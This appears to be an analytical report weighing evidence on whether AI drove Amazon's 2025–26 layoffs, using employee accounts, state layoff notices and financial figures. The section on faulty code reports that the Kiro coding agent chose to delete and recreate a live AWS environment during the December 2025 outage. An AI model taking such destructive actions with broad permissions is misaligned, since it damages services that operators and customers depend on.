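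Amazon wanted employees to use its AI tools. In February 2026, the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported, citing employees, that the company had set a target for 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was closely tracking adoption. Jack, a software engineer who had been at Amazon for more than a decade, told Bansal about a dashboard, seen by the Guardian, that recorded each team's use of generative AI. Jack said some managers aimed to have at least 80% of their team using AI tools every week. Sarah, another engineer, said the principal engineer on her team checked the dashboard daily.

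Plumb had described the same thing a month earlier, saying that if employees weren't using the tools, their managers would get a report and talk to them about it. This part of his account is better supported than anything he said about the cause of the layoffs.

Monitoring also spread to surveys and promotions. Amazon asks staff short questions when they log in each morning. Maria said these had shifted from careers and teams towards AI, and that one was whether she considered herself a "power user". Lisa, a supply chain engineer, said the template for promotion documents now included a question about how the candidate had used AI. She suspected Amazon wanted to keep people who supported its investment in AI and filter out the rest.

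Montana MacLachlan, an Amazon spokesperson, told Bansal that the company did not require teams to use AI tools or instruct managers to consider AI use in evaluations. She said it tracked use to understand whether the tools were working well. Her statement and the employees' accounts can both be true. Even without a formal rule, individual managers can try to meet a target on a dashboard, and an employee whose boss checks that dashboard every day will reasonably treat the target as a rule.

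This pressure is compatible with a plan to replace people. Sarah said she had to write out detailed procedures for the AI to follow, and that it felt like training the AI "to essentially replace you". Of the accounts from current staff, hers best fits an anticipatory layoff, though she still had her job. But Amazon also sells Kiro to other companies, so it has an ordinary commercial reason to want its own programmers to use it.

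### Why usage figures are a poor guide

By the spring of 2026, some employees were running AI tools on pointless tasks to increase their use of tokens, the small units of text or other data that AI models process. Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) described staff who automated unnecessary work with MeshClaw, an internal program for creating AI agents. Amazon had told employees that token use would not count in performance reviews, according to Fortune (2026), but several still worried that managers were watching it. One spoke of "so much pressure" to use the tools.

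A leaderboard called KiroRank also scored staff on their Kiro activity. Amazon shut it down on 29 May 2026 and gave more than one explanation. It told staff and 404 Media that the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI. It told Fortune (2026) that KiroRank had only been a beta version used by some employees, and that the company discouraged measuring developers' productivity by tokens. Heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* cited a further statement that a group of employees had built KiroRank and that it was never an official tool.

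Employees suspected that Amazon shut down its AI leaderboard because people were cheating and the cheating was expensive. Some admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated, one of them after managers complained that they weren't using AI enough. HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'* reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, came close to conceding the point when he told staff that the tool had been created with "good intentions". According to Heise, Amazon now uses a measure called "normalised deployments", which tracks how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code.

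None of these reports accuses Plumb of inflating his figures, and he described real work on the compensation system. But a high rank for Kiro use is weaker evidence of skill than it seemed in February, and it's weak evidence that AI was doing much of Amazon's work. Developers count towards the 80% target if they ask Kiro one question a week, or if they have it write a program that they then discard.

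Inflated figures could in principle have misled the people planning layoffs. A director who saw AI use rising sharply might sincerely have concluded that Amazon needed fewer programmers. However, the reports of cheating date from May, when Amazon had only recently begun to deploy MeshClaw widely, so those reports can't show what figures directors saw before January.

### Faulty code and the December outage

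Several of the staff Bansal interviewed thought AI was slowing them down. Lisa found it helpful about one time in three, and checking the results could take longer than doing the task herself. Denny, a software engineer in the retail business, complained about having to vet "half-baked" tools that colleagues had built at internal programming contests.

Denny also described a colleague who announced that an AI agent had saved him about a week of work on a new feature. When Denny looked at the code review, he found dozens of comments from other engineers pointing out basic problems. The colleague may well have saved a week, but the extra work for his reviewers offset some of that saving. This could explain why honest people at the same company give such different reports of the same tools, depending on whether they write code with AI or have to check it.

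AI tools were also involved in at least one disruption to Amazon's own services. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that in mid-December 2025 engineers had let Kiro make changes to an AWS system that shows customers what they are spending, and that the tool had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". The disruption lasted 13 hours. Employees said the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which is normally required.

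Amazon published a rebuttal blaming user error, specifically "misconfigured access controls", and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the problem affected only one service in one of its 39 geographic regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Both sides could be right about the cause, because an engineer had overly broad permissions and Kiro used them to do something drastic.

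The two sides disagree more sharply about a second incident. Employees told the Financial Times that an AI tool had been central to another disruption in recent months, and three of them named Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first told the newspaper that user error was to blame "in both instances", and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its rebuttal, Amazon said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was "entirely false". Both statements can be true only if the second incident happened outside AWS or had no effect on it. The Standard added to the confusion by placing both outages in December.

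In March, the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported that engineers met to discuss a series of outages, some linked to AI coding tools. Amazon called the review "part of normal business".

The outages are weak evidence of why Amazon cut jobs, since human engineers cause outages too. AWS's response is better evidence, because it gave the company a reason to keep engineers. AWS introduced mandatory peer review for changes to live systems, so at least in that part of the business, a second engineer now had to approve work that one engineer and a tool had been doing on their own.

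Some Amazon employees who complained about Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, evidently wanted a different AI tool. *Sloppenheimer* (Maiberg, 2026) describes an internal chat channel where staff mocked Amazon's AI tools. One employee said the channel skewed negative because people went there to vent, and that they often joked about their relief at being allowed to use Claude Code, a rival tool from Anthropic, instead of Kiro. So even if Kiro was poor in early 2026, it doesn't follow that Amazon's programmers were getting little out of AI.

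### Reports of real gains

MacLachlan told Bansal that the "vast majority" of teams said they were getting a lot of value from AI tools. MacLachlan gave no number, and neither did Amazon when it used the same phrase in its statements about the layoffs.

According to PPC Land, Galetti, who had announced both rounds of layoffs, wrote on Amazon's website in August 2026 that she had produced more than 100,000 lines of code with AI after 25 years away from programming. More than 1,500 people in her personnel division had begun building tools for an internal contest. One tool turned a manual check that took nearly four hours into an automatic one that took a second, which Amazon said would save tens of thousands of hours a year.

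The 100,000 lines are weak evidence because Galetti did not say how many of them anyone uses. The four-hour check is more interesting because, if it saves 20,000 hours a year, a single contest entry saves about as many hours as ten full-time employees work. PPC Land pointed out that Amazon did not explain how it made the estimate, and that it's unclear how many of the contest tools remained in use. Galetti did not connect any of this to the layoffs, and her account came seven months after the January round.

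AI could also reduce office work unrelated to programming in her division. Amazon's internal assistant, Aza, answers questions about benefits and pay, books meeting rooms and handles leave applications. Personnel staff do a lot of that kind of work. If Aza took over that work before October 2025, it could have directly replaced some of the staff cut there, but PPC Land's account does not specify when Amazon introduced Aza or whose work it took on.

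Most of the favourable reports, including Jassy's example of six engineers who did the work of 40, come from executives and spokespeople, who have a product to sell. The unfavourable ones come mostly from anonymous staff who agreed to talk to a reporter about their complaints. Plumb is unusual because he praised the tool but criticised the use of AI to justify layoffs, so he can't be dismissed as a salesman or as someone who disliked AI. Controlled studies are better than these accounts for measuring how much time coding tools save on average.

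### How much weight the testimony can bear

Of the seven people in this section who lost their jobs, only Diana L. said outright that AI took hers. In a random group of seven, that would be some evidence against the claim that AI replaced most of the workers Amazon laid off, but almost none against the claim that it replaced thousands. If AI had directly replaced half of those laid off, a random group of seven would include at most one of the people it replaced only 6% of the time. If it had directly replaced one in ten, or about 3,000 people, the group would include none of them 48% of the time.

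These seven are not a random sample. Reporters look for striking stories, and a heavy AI user whom Amazon fired anyway is more striking than a manager who had too few people to manage. People who lose their jobs also have reasons to prefer one explanation over another. It's easier to tell a future employer that a machine or a cheaper colleague took the job than to consider that a manager may have thought the work wasn't worth doing.

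Employees can judge some causes of the cuts better than others. They would usually notice if software had taken over their work, and if it hadn't, the colleagues who inherited that work would notice too. But they couldn't tell from their own work that a post was cut because AI might do the job next year, or because Amazon needed the money for a data centre. The directors who drew up the lists of cuts would know best, and none of them is quoted here.

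## What layoff notices to state governments show

Parts of the directors' lists are public. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires large employers to notify state governments before a mass layoff. Amazon's WARN notices for January 2026 show where it cut jobs and, in some states, which job titles it cut. New York also asks employers whether technology contributed to a layoff, and Amazon did not report that it had.

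### Who has to file

The federal law requires employers with 100 or more staff to give 60 days' notice before laying off at least 50 people at one site, according to SHRM, an association of personnel managers. New York's law is stricter. Businesses with 50 or more full-time employees in the state must file notice 90 days before laying off 250 full-time employees, or as few as 25 if those make up a third of the staff at one location.

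A notice can leave out the reason for a layoff. Amazon (2026) wrote to Virginia on 28 January about the closure of five shops and listed the 691 affected workers by job title: 508 retail associates, 159 food production associates and 24 managers. Amazon gave no reason in the notice, although it had explained the closures publicly the day before.

### New York's question about technology

In January 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul said she would make employers disclose whether layoffs were related to their use of AI. *Governor Hochul Seeks to Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements*, by Clark and Foreman, explained that the aim was to give the state's labour department data on how technology affects workers. The department added the question to its layoff notice form in March 2025. Employers tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs and must then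 name the technology, according to the National Law Review.

In roughly the first 11 months that New York's layoff notices included a checkbox for AI, 162 employers filed more than 750 notices covering nearly 28,300 workers, and none listed AI as a reason, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* The employers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026).

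Apparently, no New York notice had yet cited AI by December 2026, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). However, Giella wrote of "the year since" the change, which was by then 21 months old, so this may be the February result repeated.

Even if one employer in 100 had a reason to tick the box and would have done so, there would be a 20% chance of seeing no ticks among 162 employers. At one in 50, the chance falls to 4%. The result therefore suggests that fewer than about one employer in 50 both had an AI layoff and would admit it on this form, but it doesn't show how many had an AI layoff in total.

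### Which Amazon layoffs the New York count covers

Most of the Amazon office jobs in the February count belong to the October round. CoStar News (2025) reported in November that Amazon had filed notices for 660 Manhattan employees, including 233 at one office on West 33rd Street and 182 at its New York headquarters on Fifth Avenue. Those layoffs took effect in January 2026, so they are easy to mistake for part of the second round.

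For the second round, Amazon filed a New York notice on 28 January covering 135 people, according to *US WARN layoff notices*, a table compiled from state records. They worked at 1440 Broadway, which the Miami Herald described as a WeWork space. Fox Business' *Hundreds of NYC roles reportedly included in Amazon’s job reduction plan* relayed a New York Post report that Amazon had also laid off more than 100 other New York staff, with further filings expected. The February count may include the 135. Even with the 135 included, the notices from both rounds cover 795 people, less than 3% of the 30,000.

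Amazon gave "economic conditions" as its reason for the 660 layoffs, according to *Why AI Layoff Disclosure Laws Are Not Working*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni. A company blog is not a very reliable source, and this post mistakes the 660 workers for 660 notices. If it is right about the reason, Amazon's answer to New York conflicts with Jassy's statement to investors that money had not really driven the same round.

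Whoever filled in the form probably chose "economic" because it was the nearest available category and covers almost anything. If so, the form is poor evidence of Amazon's reasons, and the blank technology box is no more reliable than the ticked box for economic conditions.

### Why an employer might leave the box blank

AI plausibly had nothing to do with the layoffs at most of the 162 employers. In a New York Fed survey of businesses in the region, very few reported layoffs caused by AI. Firms have less to fear from answering a survey than from filing a public notice, so the survey supports the view that such layoffs were rare.

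The wording also leaves employers room to answer no, though "contributed" naturally covers any layoff where AI was one of several causes. Amazon's public denial was narrower, since the company said only that AI was not "the reason" for the vast majority of the cuts. Taken literally, the wording means Amazon should have ticked the box if AI contributed to even a handful of the 660 layoffs.

But the follow-up question asks for the name of the technology. A company that has replaced its payroll clerks with a program can name the program, but one that expects AI agents to do the work in two years has nothing to name yet and could reasonably decide that the question doesn't apply. A company cutting jobs to pay for data centres could also honestly leave the box blank, since no automation took over anyone's work. A blank box is therefore evidence mainly against direct replacement, and it provides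 little evidence about whether a company cut jobs in anticipation of AI or to fund it.

New York has done little to settle these doubts. A lawyer quoted by SHRM before the change said the governor's proposal included no guidance on how to present the information. Roberta Reardon, the state's labour commissioner, said that "defining an AI-related layoff is challenging", according to SoftwareSeni. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts and whether employers must answer.

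Employers also have a reason not to tick the AI box. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) raised this problem two months before New York added the question to its notices. Sarah Rodehorst, who runs a company that sells personnel software, later spoke of "real reputational risk" in attributing a layoff to AI, in an interview excerpted in Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). Ticking the box creates an official record that journalists and unions can quote. There seems to be no penalty for leaving it blank, since SoftwareSeni reported that the state charges employers up to $500 a day for failing to give notice, not for omitting AI.

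The person who completes the form may not know the reason for the cuts either. A manager in Amazon's personnel unit for departures signed the Virginia notice. Someone in that job would know who was leaving and when, but not necessarily why a director in another division had picked a particular team.

Employers cite AI more readily in public than on New York's forms. Nationally, they named it as a reason for 21% of the job cuts they announced in the first 11 months of 2026, according to a Challenger, Gray and Christmas count that Giella cites. Differences between New York employers and the rest could explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it. Either companies exaggerate AI's role when they speak to the public, which would be AI-washing, or they leave it out when they write to the state.

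A company can tell investors that AI is raising productivity and leave the AI box on New York's layoff form blank without lying, because the form asks only about particular layoffs. SoftwareSeni accuses Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley of sending this double message. It also accuses Amazon, because Jassy had linked AI to future job cuts. The accusation against Amazon is weaker, because Jassy's forecast was about later years and his answer to investors in October was consistent with leaving the box blank.

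The New York result is therefore weak evidence about Amazon. Every employer in the count left the box blank, including any that had replaced people with software, so Amazon's blank box does not show whether it had done so.

### The jobs Amazon cut in January

The notices are more useful as lists of who lost their jobs. Amazon's largest January filing was in Washington, its home state, where it cut 2,198 office jobs, including more than 1,400 in Seattle and about 630 in nearby Bellevue. *US WARN layoff notices* also lists 433 jobs in Santa Clara County, California, and the 135 in New York. These three figures total 2,766, or 17% of the 16,000. The total excludes New Jersey's 240, which may include shop workers. The remaining jobs were in other states, in other countries or at sites too small to require a notice. The table is also incomplete and has no Virginia notices.

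Amazon seems to have cut jobs in Washington at about the same rate as across the whole company. It has more than 50,000 office staff in the Seattle area, according to the local technology news site GeekWire, so it cut a little over 4% of them.

More than half of the Washington cuts fell on product and engineering teams, and software development was the largest category. Hundreds of the jobs were for software development engineers, in all three grades from I to III, as CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Software Developers, Engineers, Directors And Managers In Washington* reported. Amazon also cut:

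- product, project and programme managers
- business intelligence, data, security and quality assurance engineers
- applied scientists, research scientists and economists
- designers, sales staff and business analysts
- dozens of executive, administrative and personnel assistants
- directors of finance, software development, research science, design and creative marketing

GeekWire noticed many "Manager III" and "Senior Manager" titles in the software and product teams and took them as a sign that Amazon was removing layers of oversight, as Galetti had said.

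The October list for Washington was similar in size, at 2,303 jobs, but had a different mix of roles. Software engineers were again the largest group, with more than 600 jobs, or just over a quarter. The October round also cut a significant number of recruiters and personnel staff, as well as lawyers, tax specialists and advertising sales staff, who are largely missing from the January list.

### What each cause would predict

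If AI had driven the January cuts, they should have fallen hardest on certain kinds of work. The table compares the Washington list with the mix of jobs expected from each possible cause.

| Cause | Jobs it should hit hardest | The January list in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Direct replacement | Work that AI tools already did well, such as routine programming, testing and administration | Hundreds of programmers, some testers, dozens of assistants |
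| Anticipatory layoff | The same jobs, plus others that managers expected AI to reach soon | The same, plus designers and analysts |
| Cuts to fund AI | Expensive staff outside the AI teams | Directors and senior engineers, but also applied scientists |
| Pandemic overhiring | Teams that grew fastest in 2020 to 2022, and recruiters once hiring slowed | Titles don't show when a team grew; recruiters featured more in October |
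| Surplus management layers | Middle managers | Many "Manager III" and "Senior Manager" titles |
| Cheaper labour | Work that junior or overseas staff could take over | Titles don't show who inherited the work |
| A closed business | Office staff who served the grocery shops | Few titles name the business they served |

Each explanation that predicts cuts to particular job titles matches some of the titles on the list. This is partly because a technology company laying off 2,198 people will cut programmers, managers and assistants whatever its reason.

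WARN notices list only the people leaving, not how many in each occupation kept their jobs, so they can't show whether Amazon cut some occupations at a higher rate than others. Software engineers made up about 26% of the October cuts in Washington. If they were also 26% of Amazon's office staff there, the company cut them at the same rate as its other office staff, and the figure is no evidence that coding tools were involved. If they were 40% of the staff, Amazon cut them at a lower rate. GeekWire's observation about managers is consistent with Amazon's explanation that it was reducing layers of management, but a company with many managers would lay off many of them even if it chose people at random.

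The layoffs of applied scientists are weak evidence against the claim that Amazon cut jobs to fund AI. People with that title often build machine-learning systems, and a company raising money for AI would presumably want to keep them. But some applied scientists work on forecasting or pricing, and others may have been on AI projects that Amazon no longer wanted.

Amazon's January cuts fell more heavily on technical teams than the October cuts did. This may only reflect the order in which teams finished reorganising, since the legal and tax departments would naturally finish before the large engineering divisions. Improving AI coding tools could also explain the shift, but Amazon had probably settled the size of the second round by October.

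### Laws that would require fuller disclosure

Three states have since adopted or attempted requirements that go beyond a single checkbox. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2026 under which businesses with more than 50 employees may have to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). The bill would cover companies that use AI to avoid hiring people, which layoff notices never record. Its sponsors were still pressing Governor Hochul to sign it in August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), and Giella did not include it in her December survey of state laws.

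A Connecticut law signed in June took effect in October. According to Giella, it requires employers to say in their WARN notices whether job cuts are connected to AI or other technological change.

California's Senate Bill 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, requires employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology caused a mass layoff, and requires the state to publish a summary every quarter. It takes effect in July 2027, so it doesn't cover Amazon's January 2026 notices in Santa Clara County. The law leaves the existing penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. Its term "caused" is also narrower than New York's "contributed", so an employer with several reasons for a layoff may find it easier to leave AI out.

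In Congress, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025. It would require companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the US Department of Labor, which would publish the results. Members of both parties introduced a version in the House in June 2026. Giella still described it as a bill on 3 December.

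## What Amazon's headcount and spending show

The headcount and spending figures in Amazon's annual reports and quarterly results can help test whether the company overhired during the pandemic, cut jobs to fund AI or replaced staff with cheaper workers. Amazon added office staff very quickly before 2022, but its sales grew about as fast. The savings from the layoffs equal only a few per cent of what it spends on data centres and other long-lived assets, but they are large enough to matter to its profits. The public figures on junior hiring and work visas are too limited to show that Amazon replaced staff with cheaper workers.

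### The whole workforce

Amazon publishes a count of all its full-time and part-time employees, excluding contractors and temporary staff.

| Date | Employees |
|---|---|
| End of 2019 | 798,000 |
| End of 2020 | 1,298,000 |
| End of 2021 | 1,608,000 |
| End of 2022 | 1,541,000 |
| End of 2023 | 1,525,000 |
| End of 2024 | 1,556,000 |
| September 2025 | 1,578,000 |
| End of 2025 | 1,576,000 |
| June 2026 | 1,595,000 |

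Amazon doubled its workforce in the first two years of the pandemic, but this is weaker evidence of overhiring than it looks, because total headcount can rise even while the company cuts office jobs. Second-quarter results from Amazon (2026) show that the total rose by 17,000 between September 2025 and June 2026. Most of the 30,000 laid-off office staff left during those months.

Amazon's total headcount can rise during a record layoff because most of its employees work in warehouses and delivery. About 22% are office staff, based on figures in Daily Sabah's *Amazon earnings beat estimates on surging cloud growth*. For the 2026 holiday season, Amazon planned to hire 300,000 seasonal workers in the United States, ten times the number of office jobs it had cut. In most countries, it held its Prime Day sale in June in 2026 instead of July as in 2025, so the June 2026 headcount may include warehouse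 staff hired for the sale.

Most of the doubling in headcount between 2019 and 2021 therefore came from warehouse hiring. Amazon may well have hired too many warehouse workers in 2021, but that wouldn't explain why it laid off programmers in 2026.

### Did Amazon hire too many office staff?

Figures for the corporate workforce are scarcer. Outlook Business' *Amazon Beats Street View in Q3 Earnings*, citing India Today, reported that the corporate workforce tripled between 2017 and 2022. If it grew at a steady percentage rate to 350,000, Amazon had roughly 180,000 office staff at the end of 2019 and added 170,000 over the next three years. Amazon then cut 27,000 jobs in layoffs that began in late 2022 and continued into 2023, and 30,000 more in 2025 and 2026. The total of 57,000 is about a third of the estimated pandemic growth, so Amazon could still be correcting for its pandemic hiring.

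However, fast hiring is overhiring only if the company doesn't end up with enough work for the new staff. Amazon's annual sales also almost tripled, from $178 billion in 2017 to $514 billion in 2022, then rose another 39% to $717 billion in 2025. If Amazon still had about 350,000 office staff in 2025, its sales per office employee were far higher than in 2022, even after allowing for inflation. That growth should have created work for many of the surplus employees.

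In *‘AI-washing’ and ‘forever layoffs’* (Zillman, 2026), Chris Martin, a researcher at the jobs site Glassdoor, described layoffs at healthy companies as "a little bit of a hangover effect" from the hot labour market of a few years earlier. Karan Girotra also thinks Amazon is still cutting staff it hired during the pandemic. But a correction that starts three years after the hiring boom needs some explanation.

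Growth may absorb surplus workers better than surplus managers. A programmer hired too early in 2021 has enough to do once the business catches up, but an extra level of approval added that year is still unnecessary in 2025, when more decisions have to pass through it. This would fit Jassy's account of fast growth leaving too many layers.

Another possibility is that Amazon came to need fewer people for the same amount of work. The reason could be AI, or a chief executive who had become less tolerant of meetings. In either case, "overhiring" would explain why the company had so many people to cut, but not why it cut them in 2025 and 2026.

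### The drive to reduce management

Jassy had been trying to reduce the share of managers for a year before the first round of layoffs. In September 2024, he told Amazon's senior leaders to raise the ratio of individual contributors (employees who manage nobody) to managers by at least 15% by the end of March 2025.

Meeting this target would remove relatively few jobs. If Amazon had one manager for every six other office staff, a workforce of 350,000 would include 50,000 managers. Raising the ratio by 15%, to 6.9, would leave about 44,300 managers if the total stayed the same. That reduction of 5,700 is less than a fifth of the 30,000 later cuts. Amazon could also meet the target without layoffs by moving some managers into jobs where they no longer supervise people.

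The deadline passed seven months before the October round, so those cuts came on top of whatever the target had achieved. To reach 30,000 by removing managers alone, Amazon would have had to cut 60% of the managers in this example. The Washington State notices include hundreds of software engineers, which rules out anything like that. Removing management layers can explain some of the cuts, perhaps including assistants and coordinators who worked for the departed managers, but it is hard to see how it explains most of them.

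Amazon's administrative costs don't point to growing bloat either. General and administrative expenses, which cover functions such as finance, legal and personnel, fell from $11.4 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025, while sales grew by 12%. These expenses fell even though most of the laid-off staff were on the payroll for all of 2025.

Share-based pay gives a rough idea of where the office workforce shrank. In the first half of 2026, Amazon recorded 19% less of it in sales and marketing than a year earlier, but 5% more in technology and infrastructure, which includes most engineers. If coding tools had replaced a large fraction of Amazon's programmers, the technology figure would probably have fallen. This is weak evidence, because awards to a few very well-paid AI researchers can outweigh those to many ordinary programmers, and the recorded cost also depends on when Amazon granted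 the awards and how many employees forfeited them by leaving.

### Rising profits and disappearing cash

Amazon has become much more profitable, but it has also started to spend more cash than it takes in. This unusual combination is the starting point for the argument that it cut jobs to fund AI. The table uses Amazon's results, in billions of dollars. Capital expenditure is net of incentives and proceeds from property and equipment sales.

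| | 2024 | 2025 | 12 months to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 638.0 | 716.9 | 797.4 |
| Operating profit | 68.6 | 80.0 | 104.4 |
| Cash from operations | 115.9 | 139.5 | 168.3 |
| Capital expenditure | 77.7 | 128.3 | 210.7 |
| Free cash flow | 38.2 | 11.2 | −42.4 |

Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital expenditure. It can fall while operating profit rises, because a company that buys a $1 billion data centre pays up front but spreads the cost over several years in its profit figures. In its full-year results, Amazon (2026) attributed the increase in its capital expenditure in 2025 primarily to AI.

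Net profit is less useful here because it includes increases in the value of Amazon's investments, which don't provide cash for construction. It was $77.7 billion in 2025 and $62.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, but that quarter included $53.4 billion of other income, mostly from Amazon's investments in the AI company Anthropic.

Amazon's free cash flow for the previous 12 months fell from $47.7 billion in September 2024 to $14.8 billion in September 2025, when the company was already planning the October round of layoffs. In its third-quarter release, Amazon (2025) attributed the fall mainly to a $50.9 billion increase in purchases of property and equipment. The company therefore had a clear reason to look for savings that summer, before the layoffs began.

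On 5 February 2026, eight days after announcing the 16,000 cuts, Amazon said it expected capital expenditure of about $200 billion that year. Jassy raised this to $220 billion in July, mainly because memory chips had become more expensive, according to *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Most of the money is for AI, but the total also covers robots and satellites. In October Amazon kept the $220 billion figure and said it expected to spend significantly more in 2027, according to the Chinese financial news report *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026).

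### How much the layoffs save

Amazon does not publish the average cost of an office job, but $200,000 to $300,000 a year is a reasonable assumption, including salary, shares, benefits and taxes. Cutting 30,000 such jobs would save $6 billion to $9 billion a year, which is 3% to 4.5% of the $200 billion plan and 2.7% to 4.1% of the $220 billion one.

The result doesn't depend much on the assumed saving per job. At $500,000 a job, which is surely too high for an average that includes assistants and junior analysts, the saving would be $15 billion, or 7.5% of $200 billion. The July increase in the plan alone was more than twice the saving at the upper end of the original range.

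Amazon also recorded severance costs of $1.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and another $730 million in the fourth. Subtracting both leaves a first-year saving of about $3.5 billion to $6.5 billion, or roughly 2% to 3% of the original plan. The saving in 2026 was lower than that because many of the people cut in January stayed on the payroll until late April.

Part of the remaining saving is share-based pay, which dilutes other shareholders but doesn't use cash that could have bought chips. Amazon's share-based pay came to $19.5 billion in 2025, or about $56,000 per person if all of it went to 350,000 office staff. Without the shares, the annual cash saving before severance would be more like $4 billion to $7 billion.

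The severance charges are also a clue to when Amazon planned the January round. The fourth quarter ended four weeks before Galetti announced the 16,000 cuts, and the first-quarter results from Amazon (2026) don't mention a further severance charge among the items that affected profit. If the first $1.8 billion covered only the 14,000 October jobs, it averaged about $129,000 per job. That would leave $730 million for the 16,000 January jobs, or about $46,000 each, even though Amazon offered nearly identical terms in both rounds.

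A more likely explanation is that the first charge already covered some of the January layoffs, which would mean Amazon already expected part of the second round by the end of September 2025. The January group could have been cheaper to dismiss for other reasons, such as shorter service or more staff outside the United States, but a difference of almost three to one is large. The gap is further evidence that both rounds belonged to one plan.

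### Can such a small saving be the reason?

The New York Times said most analysts think the cuts free money for AI. That is hard to believe as a literal account of how Amazon pays for its data centres. Amazon's capital expenditure was $75.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to 鲍, so a full year's savings from cutting 30,000 jobs would cover about 7 to 11 days of that spending.

Amazon also had much easier ways to raise money than cutting jobs. It held $123 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of 2025. In the first half of 2026 it took on $67 billion of long-term debt, at least seven times what the layoffs save in a year. Jassy told investors in October that the company could fund its plan.

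Amazon's data-centre budget also doesn't seem to depend on what the company can save elsewhere. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, said in Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* that Amazon bases its investment on what customers say they will need, and that many of them commit to using the capacity for three or five years. By his account, Amazon would have built the data centres with or without the layoffs.

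But the analysts' view is stronger if it takes borrowing into account. The saving of $6 billion to $9 billion recurs every year, so Amazon can use it to support debt. At an assumed interest rate of 5%, it would pay the interest on $120 billion to $180 billion of debt. Amazon's total long-term debt was $129 billion at the end of June 2026.

The saving also helps protect profits from the cost of the data centres. Depreciation is the accounting charge that spreads an asset's cost over the years a company uses it. Amazon's charge for depreciation and similar items, including video content and leases, rose by $13 billion in 2025, to $65.8 billion. The saving from the layoffs would offset roughly half to two thirds of that increase, which would be valuable to an executive who wanted to show investors that profits could keep growing despite the data centres.

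The layoffs look larger still when compared with Amazon's free cash flow, which was only $11.2 billion in 2025. Even the lower estimate of the cash saving is more than a third of that.

Zillman wrote in February that Amazon was looking to cut costs "wherever it can" while it built data centres. If that is right, the small size of the saving is weak evidence against the spending having caused the layoffs. A family that has just taken on a large mortgage may cancel its magazine subscriptions because of it, even though the saving doesn't come close to covering the mortgage. The broad claim that AI caused the layoffs holds if Amazon would not have made them without the spending, even if the saving is only 3% of the bill.

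The figures therefore show that Amazon did not need to lay people off to afford its data centres, though the spending may have made executives keener to save. They also cast doubt on Jassy's statement that the October cuts were "not really financially driven", since a saving equal to about a tenth of annual operating profit is hard to overlook, whatever the main purpose was.

In October 2026, Amazon (2026) reported its highest operating margin ever, 13.9% of sales, in the same third-quarter results that disclosed the $42.4 billion cash outflow. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reported that the shares fell 7% in after-hours trading as investors worried about the cash the company was burning. The layoffs probably contributed to the record margin, but they might have saved only about $2 billion, while AWS accounted for $6.4 billion of the $10.7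 billion rise in quarterly operating profit.

### Junior staff

Some former employees, including Plumb, blamed cheaper workers for the cuts. We can't test this from Amazon's financial accounts, because the company doesn't break down its payroll by seniority or country, but there is some evidence about whom it has been hiring.

Garman told Platformer that Amazon was hiring 11,000 interns and new graduates in 2026. He has called replacing junior employees with AI "one of the dumbest things I've ever heard". His first reason for hiring junior people was that "they're your cheapest employees", and he added that they have no bad habits yet and are willing to learn new tools.

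The 11,000 figure doesn't show that Amazon was replacing expensive staff with cheaper ones. Even if all 11,000 stayed permanently and each took over a laid-off employee's job, they would fill only 37% of the 30,000 posts. Many are interns, who usually leave at the end of the summer. Amazon has also hired interns for a long time (Garman was one in 2005), so the figure would be evidence of a change only if it were much higher than in the years before the layoffs. Garman didn't compare it with earlier years.

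Amazon has also been cutting junior staff. The January notice in Washington included software engineers from the lowest grade upwards. In August 2026 the company laid off another 121 people in the state, and those at one Bellevue building ranged from entry-level engineers to a vice-president, according to *Amazon lays off 121 workers across corporate and fulfillment jobs* (Schlosser, 2026). A company that only wanted a cheaper workforce would have kept the entry-level engineers, unless their team had too many of them.

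Garman also said most of Amazon's engineers no longer spend their time writing code line by line and increasingly direct AI agents instead. That makes it more plausible that junior staff with AI tools could take over senior engineers' work, in which case cheaper labour and AI would both be causes of the layoffs. AWS sells the agents, so Garman has an interest in saying that AI changes jobs without destroying them, but senior engineers could still lose their jobs through this kind of change.

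### Workers abroad and work visas

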